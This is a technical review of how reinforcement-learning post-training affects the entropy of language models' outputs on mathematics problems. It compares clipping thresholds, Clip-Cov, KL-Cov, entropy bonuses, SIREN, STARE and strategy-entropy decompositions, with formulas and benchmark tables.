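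The formula also assumes a simpler update than AdamW, the optimizer these systems normally use. To check whether the signs carry over to AdamW, Park and colleagues took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and made one ordinary update. They then made four copies of the whole training state and ran the next update with neither limit on one copy, only the lower on another, only the upper on the third, and both on the fourth. The signs did carry over. Averaged over 18 such comparisons, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats in a single update, and the upper limit again had the larger effect, lowering entropy by about 0.0015 nats.

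### Moving the thresholds

To test how the limits affect accuracy, Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DAPO's mathematics problems three times in each configuration and averaged the results over four benchmarks. With both thresholds at 0.2, pass@32 was 53.5 percent. It rose to 58.5 percent without the upper limit and fell to 50.2 percent without the lower one. The gain from removing the upper limit is about twice the spread between repeated runs. The extra entropy barely changed average accuracy on single samples, which was 38.0 percent with both limits and 38.2 percent without the upper one.

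Jin and colleagues varied the thresholds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Final entropy | Single-sample accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
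| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

All four changes moved entropy in the direction the formula implies. A larger lower threshold permits more penalties on rare tokens, and entropy ended slightly lower. A smaller lower threshold cancels more of those penalties, and entropy ended higher. Removing both limits also raised entropy, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that the upper limit has the larger effect. Training without clipping stayed stable, although Jin and colleagues expect this only with few updates per batch.

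The effects on scores are less consistent. Clip-higher multiplied final entropy by 30, but it raised pass@64 by only 2.5 points and lowered single-sample accuracy by one point. The tighter lower limit more than doubled entropy and lowered both scores. Park and colleagues found a closer link between entropy and pass@k in another sweep, which tried 15 combinations of thresholds on grade-school problems. Higher entropy went with higher pass@32, but single-sample accuracy showed no clear trend.

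In that sweep, entropy stayed under control at a lower threshold of 0.15 but exploded at 0.1, regardless of the upper threshold. Jin and colleagues went down to 0.12 without an entropy explosion, but they used a different model and a quarter as many updates per batch. A threshold that is safe in one training set-up may therefore be unsafe in another.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A clipping threshold applies to every token in a batch. Cui and colleagues tried to restrain only the tokens that do the most damage, using the batch-wide score behind their finding that a small share of tokens dominates the covariance. For a token $y_i$ with advantage $A_i$, the score is

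$$s_i = \big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i) - \text{mean}(\log\pi_\theta)\big)\,\big(A_i - \text{mean}(A)\big),$$

with both means taken over the whole batch.

Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02 percent of the batch, or about 51 tokens in a batch of 256,000. It removes these tokens from the gradient. The ordinary clipping rule still applies to the rest.

KL-Cov ranks all tokens by score and takes the top 0.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. The selected tokens keep their gradient but incur a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the rollouts:

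$$\rho_i A_i - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta), \qquad \beta = 1.$$

KL-Cov's penalty differs from GRPO's usual KL penalty, which applies to every token and measures the distance from the starting model. KL-Cov also doesn't use the clipping rule. Its penalty is zero while the policy equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it has no effect until the second of the eight updates that Cui and colleagues make per batch. Each method takes a few extra lines of code, and verl's *Recipe* (2025) includes KL-Cov scripts for both model sizes.

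Cui and colleagues describe the danger as likely tokens with high advantages, but simple arithmetic suggests that their methods mostly select rare tokens in wrong responses. A token's score is its advantage multiplied by the difference between its log-probability and the batch average. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so if the average is −0.25, even a certain token is only 0.25 above it. With eight rollouts per problem, no advantage is larger than 2.65, so a likely token in a correct response can score at most about 0.66, which is below Clip-Cov's cutoff of 1. Rare tokens in wrong responses have no such limit, because their log-probabilities can be far below the average and multiplying by a negative advantage makes the score positive. For example, a token with a log-probability of −4.25 and an advantage of −1 scores 4. Likely tokens can reach the cutoff only while average entropy is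 above roughly 0.38 nats.

A measurement by Yu and colleagues supports this. They took a 7-billion-parameter model after GRPO training and summed a similar score over all tokens where it was positive. The top 1 percent of tokens accounted for 92 percent of the total in wrong responses, compared with 10 percent in correct responses. The extreme scores that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov target therefore occur mainly in wrong responses.

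In practice, both methods mostly keep penalties from eliminating rare alternatives. That makes them more like a tighter lower clipping limit than like clip-higher, which lets rare tokens in correct responses gain more probability. It may also explain how the methods can work even though Hao and colleagues found that the score barely predicts the effect of an individual token's update. A score that ranks most tokens badly can still give the correct sign of the effect for tokens with extreme scores.

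### Results on Qwen2.5

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on two Qwen2.5 models trained on DAPO's problems. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
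| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

(For the larger model, the plain means of the seven scores are slightly different, at 45.2, 46.5, 50.6 and 51.6, but the order is the same.)

KL-Cov gained 2.0 points over GRPO on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. Cui and colleagues think the larger model benefits more because pretraining gave it more good solutions to find once entropy collapse no longer limits it. After GRPO's entropy leveled off, KL-Cov's stayed more than ten times as high, and its responses grew longer. Developers can adjust the entropy level, which rises when Clip-Cov drops more tokens or KL-Cov uses a larger $\beta$. KL-Cov gives the steadier entropy curve of the two.

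KL-Cov's average advantage over clip-higher is uneven across benchmarks. On AIME 2024, clip-higher gained nearly as much as KL-Cov. It fell behind mostly on other benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it scored seven points below plain GRPO.

Jin and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. On single samples, Clip-Cov and plain GRPO both scored 45.0 percent, and KL-Cov scored 43.5. Both methods improved pass@64, from 71.3 percent to 75.8 with Clip-Cov and 74.4 with KL-Cov. The two groups used different starting models and sampling temperatures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that a user who reads only one answer can count on a benefit at this model size.

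Jin and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that ignores the score and drops the gradient of a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages. It reached 44.9 percent on single samples, about the same as Clip-Cov. But its pass@64 was only 73.1 percent, and its final entropy was 0.058, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov. Choosing tokens by score seems to help preserve entropy and improve results from repeated sampling, but it seems to have almost no effect on average accuracy.

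### Where these methods break

Clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit but sets no target for entropy, so the level entropy reaches depends on the rest of the training set-up. In Cui and colleagues' runs, it raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training then became unstable, and accuracy leveled off and declined. Jin and colleagues also saw entropy rise under clip-higher and warn that entropy can drift unpredictably.

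DAPO reports better results, with accuracy improving as entropy slowly rose. It also notes that too much entropy tends to bring gibberish and repetition. As another safeguard, the system averages the loss over all tokens in a group. With GRPO's usual average, training penalizes long, garbled responses too weakly, and in DAPO's tests both entropy and length rose unhealthily. Clip-higher's results in DAPO may therefore depend partly on the rest of the system.

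*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a small-scale run that trained a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. Clip-higher alone was not enough to fix the fourth. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, entropy oscillated with decreasing amplitude.

Clip-Cov can fail far more abruptly. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six objectives each, and only the Clip-Cov run on the 7-billion-parameter model broke down. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. (Their results table lists 72.8 percent for the earlier checkpoint.) Over the same interval, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. The checker grades only the boxed answer,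 so nearly every response counted as wrong regardless of its reasoning.

GRPO can't easily recover from such a state, because groups without a correct rollout provide no learning signal. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, about 98.4 percent of groups of eight have no correct rollout. Clip-Cov doesn't help either. It multiplies each token's score by the distance of the advantage from the batch average, so when nearly all advantages are zero, hardly any token scores above 1. Yu and colleagues found that during the breakdown most updates had neither a learning signal from the rewards nor any tokens for Clip-Cov to select. When the rule does select tokens, it can only cancel their updates, so it can't push the policy back toward shorter responses that end in an answer.

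This explains why training did not recover, but not why responses began to run on, and Yu and colleagues identify no trigger. They ran each configuration once and trained small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, so how often Clip-Cov fails in general is unknown. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of the six methods. Entropy alone would have been a poor warning in the failed run, because the clearest signs were response length, the share of responses with a boxed answer, and the share of groups in which rewards still differed.

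## Entropy bonuses and training on high-entropy tokens

Clipping rules permit or cancel updates that the rewards already call for. An entropy bonus adds a push of its own, by including token entropy in the quantity that the optimizer maximizes:

$$J_{\text{bonus}} = J + \alpha\,\hat H$$

Here $J$ is the GRPO objective, $\hat H$ is the average token entropy, and the coefficient $\alpha$ weights entropy relative to reward. Researchers have long used entropy bonuses in other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as the control of simulated robots. With language models, developers have struggled to find a coefficient that helps much.

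Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the resulting policy was no more accurate than the other policies they compared it with. They also tried the usual KL penalty toward the starting model, which stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

The workable range of coefficients also depends on the training set-up. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40, while 0.001 did not. The paper's version of GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, which makes them smaller, so the same coefficient may weigh more against the reward. Entropy can also spike much later in training. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang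 and colleagues, 2025), it did so only after step 1,500, when a bonus was added to a run that already used clip-higher.

### What a uniform bonus pays for

Jiang and colleagues compared their model's behavior on an AIME problem before training and after the entropy explosion. Before training, a few sensible tokens held nearly all the probability for the first word of the response, and only a small share of later positions had high entropy. After the explosion, the distribution was almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, nearly every position had high entropy, and the text was meaningless. They attribute the explosion to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the responses. A typical simulated robot controls three to six continuous quantities for up to about a thousand steps, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens several thousand times.

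The size of the vocabulary affects what an entropy bonus rewards. Suppose the policy is certain of the next token and then moves 10 percent of the probability elsewhere. If all of it goes to one sensible alternative, entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 nats. If it spreads evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens, entropy rises to 1.48 nats. The bonus is therefore about four and a half times as large for noise as for a real second option.

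The noise does more damage in longer responses. A policy that puts 1 percent of its probability on those 100,000 tokens at every position has an average token entropy of 0.17, which would look healthy on a training chart. But a 1,000-token response would contain about ten irrelevant tokens on average, and only one response in 23,000 would contain none. Each irrelevant token also makes the following text harder to predict, so uncertainty can spread from position to position. The rewards should counteract this, since garbled responses tend to fail. But if every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, and the bonus is the only remaining training signal for that group.

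Extra uncertainty is not useful at most token positions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote in response to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The most predictable tokens typically complete a word, a formula or a piece of code, where a random choice produces an error. A uniform entropy bonus rewards uncertainty at these tokens too, and it rewards variety among wrong solutions as much as among correct ones.

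*DyJR* (2026), which proposes replaying recent successes as a different remedy, tests a token-entropy bonus as a control and finds little effect on accuracy. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 29.7 percent with the bonus and 29.8 percent with GRPO alone. A second control, with a bonus that changed during training, reached 30.3 percent. Both bonus figures come from single runs of one 4-billion-parameter model, so differences this small mean little. All the runs also used an upper clipping threshold of 0.28, as in clip-higher, so the comparison can't show what a bonus would do for a run that collapses under the standard threshold, and it doesn't establish how a bonus affects pass@k.

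Cheng and colleagues measured single-sample accuracy and pass@k on four benchmarks. Average single-sample accuracy was 34.3 percent with an entropy bonus and 33.4 percent without it. For large $k$, the bonus improved pass@k on two benchmarks, lowered it on one and left the other unchanged. A plain bonus may therefore help a little if the run ends before entropy rises uncontrollably.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

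Adaptive entropy regularization avoids the search for one fixed coefficient. Jin and colleagues credit the method to the developers of the Skywork Open Reasoner 1 models. It needs a target entropy $\delta$ and a small step size $\Delta$, and repeats the following procedure at each training step:

1. Measure the policy's average token entropy.
2. If entropy is below $\delta$, include the bonus with the current coefficient $c$, then raise $c$ by $\Delta$ for the next step.
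3. If entropy is at or above $\delta$, leave the bonus out and lower $c$ by $\Delta$.

The bonus grows stronger the longer entropy stays too low, and it switches off as soon as entropy recovers. The rule as written sets no lower bound on $c$, so $c$ could become negative after entropy has been above the target for a long time. The term would then penalize entropy the next time it switched on.

The best evidence so far for an entropy bonus is a run by Jin and colleagues that set the target to the model's starting entropy, 0.366. The table compares this run with ordinary GRPO, a run with a lower target, and a run with their own method, positive-advantage reweighting, which adds no bonus. This method lowers the weight of tokens with positive advantages by 0.05 per step when entropy is below the target, and raises the weight again, up to its normal value, when entropy is above the target.

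| Method | Final entropy | Math, single sample (%) | Math, pass@64 (%) | Other tasks, single sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 19.2 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 |

On AIME 2024, the adaptive bonus with the higher target raised accuracy from 31.4 to 34.0 percent. Over all five mathematics benchmarks, the gain was less than half a point, because accuracy rose on four but fell by almost seven points on the fifth. The training data did not include programming or instruction following, and programming accuracy fell from 12.4 to 6.3 percent. The bonus improved pass@64 more than single-sample accuracy, but GRPO with one update per batch instead of four reached 74.4 percent without any bonus.

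The methods in the last two rows ended with nearly the same entropy, but their mathematics accuracy differs by 2.6 points. Unless that gap is mostly noise, how a method maintains entropy matters as well as the level it maintains.

An entropy bonus can also help preserve the gap between the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect responses. GRPO narrowed this gap, but fixed bonuses with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced the narrowing. A negative coefficient, which penalizes entropy, increased it. A bonus could therefore be useful to someone who relies on the model's probabilities to choose among responses, even if average accuracy stays the same.

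### Restricting the bonus to useful tokens

Jiang and colleagues' own method, SIREN, keeps the entropy bonus but restricts what counts toward it. At each position, SIREN ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total $p$. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, and $p$ is 0.9. SIREN keeps the first two tokens, rescales their probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, and gets an entropy of 0.64. Spreading the remaining 0.1 over a larger number of irrelevant tokens would not change this value.

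Next, SIREN discards all positions in a rollout except those where this restricted entropy is highest. The remaining values are averaged over the batch to give $\bar H'$, and the objective penalizes any distance from the average at the start of training:

$$J_{\text{SIREN}} = J - \lambda\,(\bar H' - H'_{\text{start}})^2$$

Unlike a plain entropy bonus, SIREN's term pushes entropy down when it is too high. The push gets stronger as entropy moves further from its starting value, so the term's coefficient can stay fixed during training.

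With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN averaged 46.1 percent on single samples over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for a plain entropy bonus and 44.2 for no bonus. The gain was larger under majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among 8 or 32 samples, with SIREN at 54.6 percent, the plain bonus at 49.2 and no bonus at 48.7. Part of this lead comes from very few problems, since SIREN's ten-point lead over the run without a bonus on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. Jiang and colleagues also report gains for a smaller Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

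### Entropy in the advantage

Cheng and colleagues use entropy to change how strongly the optimizer updates each token, without paying the policy for being uncertain. They add a term to the token's advantage $A_t$:

$$A_t' = A_t + \min\!\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big)$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\kappa$ is 2. The optimizer treats the entropy $H_t$ as a constant, so it does not directly maximize it. For a token in a correct response with an advantage of 1, an entropy of 1.5 raises the advantage to 1.5, while an entropy of 0.1 raises it only to 1.04. For a token in a wrong response with an advantage of −1, the same entropies give −0.5 and −0.96. The added term never changes the sign of the advantage.

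Entropy-based advantage shaping tends to lower entropy. After 2,000 steps with clip-higher, entropy was 0.17 with the extra term and 0.34 without it. Without clip-higher, entropy fell to 0.03. The lower entropy is unsurprising because the formula strengthens positive advantages and weakens negative ones, while positive-advantage reweighting does the reverse to prevent collapse. Cheng and colleagues intend the policy to become more confident at these positions, and they found that it wrote longer responses, used more logical connectives and checked its own work more.

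They report higher single-sample accuracy than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.2 points, for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On AIME 2024, the model's pass@256 was 66.7 percent before any reinforcement learning, 46.7 percent after GRPO, and 56.7 percent with their method, which therefore recovered half of what GRPO had lost. On the mathematics version of the model, pass@256 was 6.2 points higher than with GRPO on AIME 2025 and 3.3 points lower on AIME 2024.

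Two other groups found less benefit on that mathematics model. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the extra term raised single-sample accuracy by about half a point and lowered pass@64 by 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered single-sample accuracy from 44.2 to 43.5 percent and majority-vote accuracy by a larger amount.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

Wang and colleagues went further and dropped the gradient of all but the 20 percent of tokens in each batch at the positions with the highest entropy. They otherwise ran DAPO as usual, including clip-higher, starting from Qwen3 base models of three sizes. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

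| Model size | All tokens (%) | Top 20% only (%) | Gain, average | Gain, AIME 2025 | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 | +4.8 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 | +11.0 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80 percent of tokens made it much less accurate. For the two larger models, training on the top 10 percent was slightly worse than training on the top 20 percent, and training on all tokens was clearly worse.

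It makes sense that four fifths of the tokens are dispensable, since most of them would barely have changed the policy. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is the advantage times $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. At a position with an entropy below 0.01, the leading token has a probability above 0.998, so when the policy samples it, the gradient is at most 0.002 times the advantage. For a token with probability 0.5, it is 0.5 times the advantage.

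Wang and colleagues suggest that discarding the low-entropy tokens helped the larger models by leaving more room for exploration, since entropy stayed higher with the top 20 percent of tokens than with 10, 50 or 100 percent until accuracy began to level off. They suspect the smallest model lacks the capacity to benefit. Responses also became longer at every model size, and some of the improvement may come from the additional reasoning. When they continued training the largest model with a higher length limit, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5 to 68.1 percent.

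The weak result at 8 billion parameters has some outside support. Jiang and colleagues applied the same restriction to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that single-sample accuracy was slightly lower than with all tokens (43.3 versus 44.2 percent), while majority-vote accuracy was slightly higher. Wang and colleagues saw an improvement on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but gave it little weight because accuracy was low with either method.

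### Surprising tokens instead of uncertain positions

Selecting positions by entropy has a drawback for preventing collapse, because it treats all tokens at a position alike, whether rewarding them would raise or lower entropy. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, rewarding the first token lowers entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. Surprisal, defined as $-\log\pi$ for the sampled token, distinguishes the three, at 0.36 for the first token, 1.61 for the second and 2.30 for the third.

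*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference. It ranks the tokens in correct rollouts by surprisal and multiplies the advantages of the top 10 percent by 1.1. A gate applies this extra weight only while average entropy is below a target of 0.3; otherwise, training is ordinary GRPO. A second version also multiplies the advantages of the most surprising tokens in wrong rollouts by 0.9, which softens the penalties on rare alternatives.

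A 10 percent change can be enough because the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it nearly cancel. Let $\Lambda$ be the net downward pressure on entropy in a batch, and $\Gamma$ the upward contribution of the rare tokens in correct rollouts. If training multiplies the weight of those tokens by $W$, the change in entropy is proportional to

$$-\big[\Lambda - (W-1)\,\Gamma\big],$$

so entropy stops falling at $W = 1 + \Lambda/\Gamma$. With an upward contribution of 100 and a net downward pressure of 3, a weight of 1.03 is enough. In tests without the gate, a weight of 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, weights of 1.05 and above made it rise, and weights of 2 and above made it diverge. With the gate, every weight from 1.05 to 1.5 kept entropy near the target.

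The 10 percent cutoff approximates the exact threshold at each position, which would take too much computation to calculate. Early in training, about 60 percent of the selected tokens were ones that raise entropy when reinforced, and this share later grew to about 95 percent.

The next table compares the simpler version of STARE with Luo and colleagues' baseline, which is GRPO without a KL penalty and with some of DAPO's other changes. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

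| Starting model | Type of task | Baseline (%) | STARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Long reasoning | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Short reasoning | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning with tools | 53.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Long reasoning | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Short reasoning | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Short reasoning | 56.1 | 60.7 |

Luo and colleagues also report scores for many competing methods, but they copied most of them from earlier papers that used different training data, so their own baseline is the fairer comparison. They made one update per batch. Clip-higher has no effect in this setting, but STARE still works because it doesn't depend on clipping.

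The gains are much larger than those Jin and colleagues measured for entropy control on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training time may explain part of the difference. The baseline's AIME accuracy peaked around step 1,000, after its entropy had collapsed, while STARE's kept improving until the run ended at step 5,000. Luo and colleagues also used about six times as many training problems as Jin and colleagues. They tested eight versions of the method that strengthened or weakened different groups of tokens. All eight prevented collapse and raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 37.1 percent to between 39.6 and 44.2 percent. This is good evidence that preventing collapse helps in a long training run. More entropy isn't always better, though. Without the gate, entropy settled too high and training suffered.

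### Are high-entropy tokens forks between methods?

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they think these tokens steer a response toward one line of reasoning or another. The words with the highest average entropy in their sample include "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Cheng and colleagues also found high entropy at logical connectives and in sentences where the model checks its work. Training seems to change few of the positions where entropy is highest. When Wang and colleagues measured entropy on the same responses using a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training, 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same.

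To test the idea, they sampled answers to AIME problems with one temperature at positions where entropy exceeded 0.672 nats and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those positions worked far better than raising it elsewhere, where it could turn the output into nonsense. Randomness at high-entropy positions therefore does little harm, and some of it seems necessary.

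The temperature test doesn't show that the alternatives lead to different methods. If "thus", "so" and "therefore" are equally likely, the entropy is 1.10, well above the threshold, but the solution may continue the same way after any of them. Several high-entropy tokens may also belong to one passage where the model has several likely ways to proceed, so a large number of these tokens doesn't imply a large number of decisions.

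An experiment in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) bears on this second point. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote one solution to each AIME 2026 problem, then four new continuations from each of four chosen points in that solution, for 17 solutions per problem. If the most uncertain tokens are forks between methods, branching there should be an efficient way to find a correct solution. The table gives the share of problems with at least one correct solution, averaged over five repetitions.

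| Where the branches start | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 10.0 |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 12.0 |
| Equal intervals | 13.3 |
| Highest-entropy tokens, at least 5% of the solution apart | 14.0 |
| Highest-entropy tokens, at least 10% apart | 15.3 |
| Start of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3 |

Branching at the highest-entropy tokens did worse than branching at equal intervals, which ignores entropy, apparently because the high-entropy tokens were clustered. Among the selected tokens, 23.6 percent of pairs were within 5 percent of the solution's length of each other, compared with 8.9 percent for random positions. Most of the search could therefore go into rewriting a single passage. Forcing the branches apart, while still using the same entropy values to choose them, raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 14.0 and then 15.3 percent.

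Spacing doesn't explain everything, since whole sentences did even better. Averaging entropy over a sentence may find places where the model is unsure what to do next, and starting at the beginning of the sentence lets it reconsider the whole step. But the evidence is limited, because the rates of 12.0, 15.3 and 17.3 percent come from one small model and correspond to 18, 23 and 26 successes in 150 attempts (30 problems, five repetitions each).

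Yu and colleagues also measured how much the new continuations from each point differed, using the distance between numerical representations of their text. Choosing the highest-entropy tokens produced the most varied continuations of any selection rule, with an average distance of 0.107. Requiring the chosen tokens to be at least 10 percent apart reduced the average distance between continuations to 0.101, yet the model solved more problems.

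## Why token entropy does not count solution strategies

Suppose two policies solve the same problem correctly every time, always in exactly 100 tokens. One of them chooses evenly between two strategies at a single token, and every other token follows with certainty. The other always uses the same strategy, but at 30 places it chooses evenly between two interchangeable wordings, such as "so" and "thus". Each even choice adds log 2, or 0.693 nats, so the policies compare as follows:

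| Policy | Strategies | Possible responses | Sequence entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice of strategy | 2 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Thirty choices of wording | 1 | 1,073,741,824 | 20.8 | 0.208 |

On a training chart, the policy with one strategy would have 30 times the token entropy of the policy with two strategies. Sequence entropy ranks them the same way, because it equals token entropy multiplied by response length when all responses are the same length. Both measures include the uncertainty in every choice the policy makes, and a solution usually has many more places to vary the wording than to change the method.

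Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, illustrate the difference between token variation and strategy variation with the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. Two solutions can both use the quadratic formula, with one simplifying the square root step by step and the other writing the simplified form directly. They share a strategy but differ in many tokens. Factoring the equation into $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ is a different strategy, but the text of that solution may differ from the other two no more than they differ from each other.

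### Splitting entropy into its parts

Yu and colleagues, whose experiments included the Clip-Cov breakdown, split sequence entropy into parts that separate these kinds of variety. They use the chain rule for entropy, under which the uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about the first plus the uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known.

Let $Y$ be the response, let $R$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the policy's chance of being correct. The checker works out $R$ from $Y$, so $Y$ and $R$ together are no more uncertain than $Y$ alone. The chain rule then gives

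$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y\mid R=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0).$$

Now let $Z$ be the strategy of a correct response. The full response determines its strategy, so the same step works again within the correct responses:

$$H(Y\mid R=1) = H(Z\mid R=1) + H(Y\mid Z, R=1).$$

Putting the two together gives four terms:

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{H(R)}_{\text{success or failure}} + \underbrace{(1-p)\,H(Y\mid R=0)}_{\text{variety among failures}} + \underbrace{p\,H(Z\mid R=1)}_{\text{variety of strategies}} + \underbrace{p\,H(Y\mid Z,R=1)}_{\text{variety of wording}}$$

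(Yu and colleagues also separate correct answers with sound reasoning from correct answers with flawed reasoning, since a checker that reads only the final answer accepts both.)

In the earlier geometry problem, 45 percent of rollouts succeed with coordinates, 5 percent succeed with similar triangles, and half fail. We assume that each strategy has 1,000 equally likely wordings and that the failures are spread evenly over a million responses. The table compares this policy with two policies that training could produce, both of which always answer correctly.

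| Term | Before training | After: both strategies, evenly | After: coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety among failures | 6.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of strategies | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Variety of wording | 3.45 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Total | 11.2 | 7.6 | 6.9 |

Before training, the strategy term makes up 1.4 percent of the total. Both trained policies have lost more than 3 nats, and you can't tell from the totals alone which one still uses similar triangles. If the coordinates-only policy had 3,000 phrasings instead of 1,000, its total would be 8.0, higher than the two-strategy policy's.

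Token entropy is even harder to interpret. It splits into an average over correct responses and an average over wrong ones,

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p\,H_{\text{tok},+} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{tok},-},$$

but it has no separate term for strategies. It can also fall just because accuracy rises. If token entropy is 0.2 in correct responses and 0.3 in wrong ones, an increase in accuracy from 20 to 80 percent lowers the overall figure from 0.28 to 0.22, even if the policy writes both kinds of response exactly as before.

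To turn the strategy term into a count, Yu and colleagues take the exponential of the strategy entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\big(H(Z\mid R=1)\big)$$

This is the effective number of strategies. An even split among four strategies gives 4, a 90/10 split between two gives 1.38, and a 99/1 split gives 1.06. The two policies at the start of this section correctly score 2 and 1. The formula doesn't include wording or accuracy, but using it still requires deciding which solutions share a strategy. Automatic methods for doing this vary in how well they match human labels.

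### Which losses are harmless

A fall in entropy is harmless, and often desirable, when the lost variety was in wrong responses or in wording. Training is meant to move probability from wrong responses to right ones, and most users would not miss having several ways to write up the same method. The exception is problems the policy has never solved. All of its entropy on those problems is among failed responses, and if it commits to one failed approach, it is less likely to find a first correct solution.

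The success-or-failure term alone is a poor guide because it is largest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when the policy always succeeds or always fails.

Only a fall in strategy entropy removes ways of solving the problem. Yu and colleagues call a substantial fall in the effective number of strategies "correct-solution mode collapse". They reserve "harmful collapse" for cases where pass@k at large $k$, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem, also gets worse. The distinction seems sensible, because a lost strategy might never have solved anything that the remaining ones couldn't.

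A rise in token entropy is as ambiguous as a fall. *DyJR* points out that a rise doesn't show that a policy has kept useful alternative strategies.

### What different objectives favor

Suppose a problem has two strategies. A correct response can express strategy A in 900 equally good ways and strategy B in 100, and everything else the policy might write is wrong. The best possible policy then depends on the training objective:

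| Objective | Shares of A and B in the best policy | Effective strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Any split | 1 to 2 |
| Expected reward with a KL penalty | As among the starting model's correct responses | As among the starting model's correct responses |
| Expected reward plus sequence entropy over correct responses | 90/10 | 1.38 |
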